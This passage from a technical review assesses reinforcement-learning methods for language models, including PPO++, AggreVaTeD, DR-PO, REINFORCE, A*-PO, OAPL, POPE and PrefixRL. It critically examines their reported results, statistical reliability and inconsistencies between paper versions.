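The five algorithms are effectively tied on CIDEr-D. Reinforcement learning clearly improves on the SFT model, with PPO adding 2.59 points to its score, but replacing PPO with D²LOLS adds only another 0.05, which is well within the variation between runs.

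The evidence that D²LOLS beats PPO is slightly stronger on SPICE. Its lead of 0.22 is larger than either standard deviation, so it may be real, but it is less than 1% of the score. AggreVaTeD trails PPO by 0.17, which is also more than the variation between runs.

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* claims, in the abstract on its NeurIPS listing, improvements over PPO on CommonGen and TL;DR "across a variety of metrics beyond the one we optimized for". In the paper's second version, BLEU-4 is the only such metric for CommonGen, since CIDEr-D and SPICE are both part of the reward.

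The team also split the CommonGen prompts by difficulty, counting those with three given words as easy and those with more as hard. According to the main text, SFT and PPO do notably worse on hard prompts, while all the guided algorithms, including PPO++, have a smaller gap. According to the chart's caption, however, SFT and PPO++ have the large gap. The smaller gap for AggreVaTeD, LOLS and D²LOLS is more reliable than any claim about PPO++ because it appears in both passages.

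The second version also gives the KL coefficient inconsistently, as 0.001 in its list of settings and 0 in the text below. The first version gives 0 in both places, so the 0 in the second version's text is probably left over from the first. Training fell from 66.4 million steps to 1.28 million between the versions, so comparing their CommonGen scores cannot show the effect of any one setting.

The sample outputs have a similar problem. The second version reports new training settings and scores, but its IMDB and CommonGen examples are identical to those in the first, so they almost certainly come from the older models. They still show why a reader needs to check similarity scores. For the words "dress", "perform" and "stage", the SFT model generated "A young girl in a black dress is performing on a stage." PPO's output was "performers dress up on the stage", which uses the words but is stranger.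 D²LOLS generated a natural sentence about a woman performing in a dress.

### Summarization: the best case for PPO++

TL;DR is the closest of the three tasks to real RLHF because its reward comes from human preferences. The second version also tests "best-of-8" sampling, in which a model writes eight summaries and the reward model picks one.

| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Win rate | Reward, best of 8 | Win rate, best of 8 |
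|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-J | 1.57 | 14.07 | 44.12% | – | – |
| SFT | 5.68 | 14.09 | 44.29% | 5.98 | 47.60% |
| PPO | 6.01 | 15.05 | 54.25% | 6.20 | 57.53% |
| PPO++ | 6.11 | 14.53 | 55.01% | 6.52 | 60.30% |
| AggreVaTeD | 5.93 | 14.69 | 48.98% | 6.11 | 54.12% |

With ordinary sampling, PPO++ has a win rate 0.76 percentage points higher than PPO's. With about 6,550 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so the choice of prompts could easily produce a lead this small by chance. With best-of-8 sampling, the lead grows to 2.77 points, which is more than three standard errors.

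That calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts. Retraining PPO and PPO++ with other seeds would also change both win rates by an unknown amount, and a single run of each isn't enough to tell whether 2.77 points is large compared with that change.

Perplexity also changes unexpectedly in the best-of-8 results. In this paper, it depends on the probabilities that a model gives to the reference summaries, so choosing among the model's own summaries shouldn't affect it. It stays at 14.09 for the SFT model, but falls from 14.53 to 13.42 for PPO++, from 14.69 to 13.53 for AggreVaTeD, and only slightly, from 15.05 to 14.87, for PPO. The best-of-8 results may come from different checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) or from a different calculation, so the extra samples may not account for the whole rise from 55.01% to 60.30%.

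#### More reward for less drift

PPO++ has a more consistent advantage when reward is compared with drift from the starting model. Relative to the SFT model, PPO increased reward by 0.33 and perplexity by 0.96, while PPO++ increased them by 0.43 and 0.44. Chang, Brantley and their co-authors also plotted five checkpoints of each algorithm, from iterations 20 to 100. PPO++ mostly matched or exceeded PPO's reward at a lower perplexity. Some of its checkpoints also did so at a lower KL divergence from the SFT model, whereas most of PPO's high-reward checkpoints had moved further away.

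A policy that gets the same reward with less drift is less likely to have got it by exploiting errors in the reward model. The guide's openings may explain the lower drift. The mixing parameter for PPO++ was 0.6 on this task, so the SFT model generated 60% of the openings, compared with 20% in the other two tasks. But the five checkpoints all come from one run, so they are not independent, and the pattern could be specific to that run.

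AggreVaTeD finished 5.27 percentage points behind PPO on TL;DR, a gap far too large for sampling error over prompts to explain, though it improved on its guide by 4.69 points. The team calls D²LOLS the best of both worlds but reports no TL;DR result for it.

#### How far to trust the judge

The win rates depend on Llama2-13B-chat's ratings, which are strange at the bottom of the table. The SFT model and untrained GPT-J have almost equal win rates, 44.29% and 44.12%, although their reward model scores differ by more than four points. Higher in the table, PPO and best-of-8 sampling from the SFT model have nearly the same reward, 6.01 and 5.98, but their win rates differ by almost seven percentage points.

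Some disagreement between the judge and the reward model is desirable, since a judge that always agreed with the reward model would be useless as a check on it. The near-tie between a trained summarizer and an untrained one is harder to explain, and suggests the judge misses differences people would notice. The two summarizers do get different word-overlap scores, although one score looks like a misprint. The SFT model has a ROUGE-2 of 0.25, but only 0.13 when the reward model picks the best of its eight summaries.

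Neither version of the paper includes human ratings of the outputs, but two printed TL;DR examples suggest what human raters might have found. In one post, a man suspects that his wife's friend Julie is stealing money from them, and mentions that Julie has no other close friends in town. The PPO++ summary wrongly says that the wife has no other close friends in town. AggreVaTeD's summary says that the couple lost $120 in the past two weeks, whereas the post describes thefts of $20 and $30, months apart. PPO's summary is accurate but spends most of its length on the man's low opinion of Julie. In the other example, a post about an impounded dog, PPO++ produces a complete and accurate summary, while PPO's breaks off mid-sentence. Two examples can't rank the algorithms, but a win rate from a weak judge could hide factual errors like these.

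### An unclear setting and the released code

The AggreVaTeD results are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define the mixing parameter consistently. In the first version's pseudocode, it is the share of openings that the learner writes, both in AggreVaTeD and in the AggreVaTeD half of LOLS. In the second version, it is the learner's share in one of these algorithms and the guide's share in the other.

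The value was 0.8 on IMDB and CommonGen, so the learner wrote either 80% of the openings or 20%. The ambiguity matters much more on TL;DR, where the value was 1.0. Under the first reading, the learner wrote every opening and the guide wrote every ending, as in standard AggreVaTeD. Under the second, the guide wrote both, and the learner never trained on its own openings. Kai-Wei Chang and colleagues had warned against this arrangement in 2015, and it could explain AggreVaTeD's weak results on TL;DR. The first reading is more likely because it matches the paper's description of the method.

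The team released its code as TRIL, the *Transformers Reinforcement and Imitation Learning Library*. The project page lists PPO and all four guided algorithms for each of the three tasks, including D²LOLS on TL;DR, which is missing from the paper. It also describes ready-made scripts for IMDB and TL;DR and separate configuration files for algorithms and tasks. The page doesn't define the mixing parameter, so anyone repeating the AggreVaTeD experiments would need to check the source code to see which model writes the openings.

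## What became of the idea after 2023?

Ten months after the first version of *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, four of its five authors published a simpler method, DR-PO (Chang, Zhan et al., 2024). It keeps the restarts but takes the partial texts from a stored dataset, so it needs no live guide. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* cites the 2023 paper and describes PPO++ as a close relative of DR-PO. The group then moved on to algorithms that don't use partial texts, while other researchers began training reasoning models from partial solutions to mathematics problems.

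### Restarting from stored text

DR-PO first fits a reward model to human preferences in the usual way. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Pick a stored text at random and cut it off at a random point.
2. Let the learner write the rest.
3. Score the result with the reward model and subtract a KL penalty.
4. Update the learner with PPO, using the tokens it wrote itself.

Implementing DR-PO in an existing PPO program requires changing only where generation starts. DR-PO also takes less compute than PPO++ because no model has to generate openings during training.

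The guarantee compares the finished learner $\hat\pi$ with any policy $\pi^\star$ that the stored data covers:

$$V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \big(\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{C'}\big)\,\epsilon_{\text{reward}} + 2H\sqrt{C}\;\epsilon_{\text{value}} + \epsilon_{\text{opt}}$$

$C$ is the coverage ratio from the PPO++ bound, but for whole texts and with the SFT model in place of the guide. $C'$ is the same ratio for policies that stay within a certain KL distance of the SFT model. The three errors come from the reward model, from the estimates of the learner's expected reward, and from stopping after a limited number of updates. With enough data and suitable settings, the learner is almost as good as $\pi^\star$, or better. The bound compares the two on the true reward behind the human preferences, so it includes the effect of errors in the reward model. The 2023 bound for PPO++ took the reward as given.

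Coverage remains the weak point, since $\sqrt{C}$ would still be about 17 million in the 48-token example used for PPO++. The proof also uses natural policy gradient, an update rule that PPO only approximates.

For the TL;DR experiments, the team trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries of 600 test posts with human-written ones. The baselines were PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The team also tested the trained models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training.

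| Training | TL;DR win rate | TL;DR reward | KL from SFT model | News win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.6 ± 0.2% | −0.51 | – | 10.5% |
| DPO | 52.6 ± 0.4% | – | 37.33 | 6.0% |
| PPO | 62.3 ± 2.5% | 1.17 | 16.32 | 8.5% |
| DR-PO | 70.2 ± 1.7% | 1.52 | 16.84 | 12.0% |

(The SFT entry in the last column is a separate model that trained on news summaries.)

This is much better evidence than the 2023 summarization results. The TL;DR figures come from three runs instead of one, and DR-PO's lead of 7.9 percentage points over PPO is more than three times the variation across either method's runs. GPT-4 also seems to be a more discerning judge than Llama2-13B-chat. The news results are weaker because every model loses to the reference summaries at least 88% of the time, and the 3.5-point lead over PPO has no estimate of variation. In a third test, on the Anthropic HH dialogue data, GPT-4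 rated DR-PO's answers above those of PPO and DPO at all three model sizes, from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

There are still no human ratings, and the experiments don't test a guide model. The theory assumes that the stored texts come from the SFT model, but in the TL;DR experiments the learner restarted from human-written reference summaries, whose openings may well be better than anything the SFT model would write. The results therefore support restarting from good partial texts, but they don't show that a language model can supply them.

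The team also varied the share of trials that restarted from stored text, running each setting once. The win rate was 60.7% with no restarts, 61.7% with a quarter, 66.5% with half, 64.3% with three quarters and 68.5% when every trial was a restart. Kai-Wei Chang and colleagues had warned in 2015 of a failure when a reference writes every opening. That failure doesn't show up here, possibly because random cuts sometimes fall close to the start of a summary, so the learner still writes most of it.

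### The whole answer as one action

Two months before DR-PO appeared, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that RLHF doesn't need to model partial texts. Because the reward arrives only at the end, they treated the whole answer as a single action (the bandit view) and used REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm than PPO. REINFORCE makes an answer more probable if its reward is above a baseline and less probable if it is below, and it needs no value network. A variant called RLOO samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with a baseline equal to the average reward of the others.

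GPT-4 again acted as the judge, on TL;DR and on the HH dialogues:

| Method | Action | TL;DR | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | Whole answer | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four samples | Whole answer | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Comparing the two middle rows best addresses the objection, because vanilla policy gradient lacks most of PPO's other components. Treating the answer as one action gained between 0.3 and 3 points in that comparison, which is small, but it also meant training one fewer network. PPO's much larger deficit may partly reflect a poor baseline. On the HH task with Llama, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE.

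These results are evidence against estimating a separate advantage for every token, as PPO and AggreVaTeD do. Ahmadian and colleagues started every answer from the prompt alone, so their results don't show whether restarts help. A learner can start from a partial text and still treat everything it writes after that as one action.

Their argument also depends on a starting model that already gives most of its probability to plausible texts. Such a model nearly always writes a summary that earns partial credit, so this is enough for summarization, but not for a mathematics problem that the model gets wrong every time.

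### From PPO to regression

Chang, Brantley and Sun's own later algorithms also treat the answer as one action. In REBEL (2024), which they developed with Zhaolin Gao and others, the learner compares two answers to the same prompt and adjusts their relative probability until the change fits the difference between their rewards. This is a regression problem, which doesn't need PPO's clipping or value network.

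The next step brought back a fixed second model in a different role. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, introduced A\*-PO, which asks a fixed reference model for eight complete answers to each training prompt before the learner starts training. The rewards of those answers give an estimate of how well the prompt can be answered:

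$$\hat V(x) = \beta \ln \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} e^{\,r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ is 0.5, as in the experiments. If the reference model gets two of the eight right, $\hat V$ is about 0.48. A correct answer from the learner then has an advantage of 0.52 and a wrong one has $-0.48$. If the reference model gets seven right, $\hat V$ is 0.94, so another correct answer teaches the learner little and a mistake counts heavily. During training the learner writes one answer per prompt and reduces the squared error

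$$\Big(\beta' \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2$$

where $\beta'$ is a second, smaller constant.

This method resembles AggreVaTeD, which also estimates values from a fixed model's text. But AggreVaTeD uses the guide's average result, while the formula above gives extra weight to the reference model's best answers. With a very large $\beta$, the formula would return the average (0.25 in the first example), and with a very small one it would return the best of the eight. The reference model doesn't write any part of the learner's text, so it doesn't help the learner find a good answer.

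The main benefit of A\*-PO is faster training. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics took 11.0 hours with A\*-PO, including the time for the reference answers. It took 20.5 hours with PPO and 20.2 with GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt. Accuracy on the MATH500 test was 76.2% for A\*-PO, 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO.

In OAPL, the second policy is an older copy of the learner. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) use this copy to generate all the training answers, estimate $\hat V$ and anchor the KL term. They update it only occasionally, after about 400 training steps in their programming experiment. Their model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public programming model with the same starting point, using about 200,000 sampled answers instead of 650,000. They couldn't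 reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%, so this comparison uses the lower score they measured. They don't cite the 2023 paper, and OAPL doesn't use a guide in that paper's sense.

### Use at Databricks

Ritter and colleagues list Chang as an employee of Databricks, a data and AI company. *KARL* (2026) describes how the company's research team used OAPL to train GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to answer questions by searching collections of documents. Training raised the model's average score across six tasks from 52.6 to 58.9, although it covered only two of them. When the model combined ten parallel attempts into one answer, it scored 67.5, level with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest outside model in the comparison. Much of that last increase came from the extra attempts. When both models had 20 attempts, the trained model led the original by 1.9 to 5.9 points, depending on the task.

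According to Databricks' *Meet KARL*, this research is "making its way into" the company's commercial agents. In the Databricks interview *Custom Models at Scale*, Jonathan Frankle, the company's chief AI scientist, says that Knowledge Assistant 2.0 runs on a new custom model. Databricks trained the model with reinforcement learning, but Frankle doesn't name the algorithm. A link to OAPL is plausible but undocumented. None of this is evidence that anyone has used PPO++ or AggreVaTeD in a released model, since OAPL has no guide to write openings or endings.

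KARL's training data also leaves out every question that the model answered wrongly in all eight attempts. OAPL's programming experiment does the same, and A\*-PO offers it as an option. These algorithms have no correct answer to learn from on such questions, so a guide's opening could help most there.

### Problems that the model never solves

Problems that a model fails on every attempt are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics training set, and it failed all 32 on more than half of them. GRPO bases each answer's advantage on its reward minus the average reward of its group. If every answer scores 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

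The usual remedies didn't help. Rewarding the model for less predictable text made its output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Adding easier problems made matters worse, because training kept improving the model on problems it could already solve, which hindered learning on the hard ones.

POPE starts the model from part of a human-written solution instead. For each of 256 hard problems, the team looked for the shortest opening of the solution from which the untrained model succeeded at least once. The model trains on each problem equally often with and without this opening. It receives the opening as part of the prompt, with an instruction to build on it, and learns only from what it writes itself. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.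 AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 | 29.06 |
| Hard problems | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 | 31.04 |
| Hard problems with openings | 15.50 | 42.53 | 53.12 | 37.81 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 | 37.03 |
| The same with openings | 13.98 | 36.42 | 62.01 | 40.45 |

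When the model trained only on hard problems, the openings raised pass@1 by just two points. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already reached 13.55%, so some of these problems were easier than the selection test suggested. In the realistic case, where hard problems are a minority of the training set, the openings raised pass@1 on the hard problems from 2.24% to 13.98%. The model had trained on those problems, however, and the gain on new ones was smaller, at 3.4 points on HMMT and practically nothing on AIME.

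*KARL* contains some contrary evidence. After one round of training, the model could at least occasionally solve 37% of the search questions it had originally failed in all 16 attempts. The team had excluded these questions from training, so the skill had carried over from easier ones. But failing 16 times is a much weaker test than POPE's, which required 128 failures. A model with a 3% chance of success fails 16 times in a row about 61% of the time.

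#### Does the skill carry over to the bare prompt?

Users won't supply the first part of a solution, and a learner trained with it could in principle learn to finish solutions but not to start them. POPE's results on the hard set suggest that this doesn't happen, but POPE also trains on prompts without these openings, so its results can't isolate the effect of the openings.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Reuse your FLOPs*. Their method, PrefixRL, normally trains on problems both with and without openings, but they also trained a model only on problems with openings. That model still improved substantially on problems without openings. They call this back-generalization and attribute it to the network's shared parameters, since a change that helps the model finish a solution also affects how it begins one.

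Qu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a model that starts from a given opening also practises on steps it could have reached without it. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or revisit anything in the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening but fewer without it, as the explanation predicts. This could also explain why one fixed opening per problem is enough, even though the theory of coverage calls for many. They cite DR-PO for that theory, but they don't cite the 2023 paper.

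PrefixRL takes its openings from the model's own answers. The team sampled answers to each hard problem until one was correct, then cut that answer at several points. The strongest baseline applied SFT on the same correct answers, then ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the baseline's training reward with half the computation, including the computation used to find the correct answers. Its final accuracy on the training problems without openings was more than three times as high, and it improved pass@1 on AIME 2025 by 12%.

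The accompanying theory resembles the argument for PPO++. Setlur and colleagues constructed a problem in which the number of samples ordinary reinforcement learning needs is exponential in the length of the answer. For PrefixRL the number is only polynomial, because it learns the last steps first and works backwards. If finding a correct answer takes at most $R$ attempts, their measure of the distance between the starting model and the correct answers grows only with $\log R$. For 1,000 attempts that is about 7, far smaller than the coverage ratios in the earlier bounds. However, the theory assumes that some policy in the learner's model class can reproduce all the correct answers exactly.

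In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated the openings for a learner that was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. This is very close to the 2023 setup, in which one language model wrote openings for another. The gains were similar to those from openings taken from the learner's own text.

### Learning from the solution or from a teacher

As an alternative, Qu and colleagues used SFT to train the model to reproduce complete human solutions, but pass@1 on the hard problems was only 2.0%. The AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%, probably because people write solutions in a very different style from the model's own reasoning. The team also tried LUFFY, which adds the complete solution to the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, but couldn't get it to train stably on these problems.

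On-policy distillation avoids the mismatch in style by having the learner write the whole answer. The learner is then trained towards a teacher model's probabilities for each token, which provides feedback at every token even when the final answer is wrong. AggreVaTeD scores tokens by reward, whereas distillation trains the learner to imitate the teacher, and Qu and colleagues note that the teacher's ability therefore limits what the learner can achieve. Distillation also requires access to the teacher's probabilities, while a guide only has to supply text.
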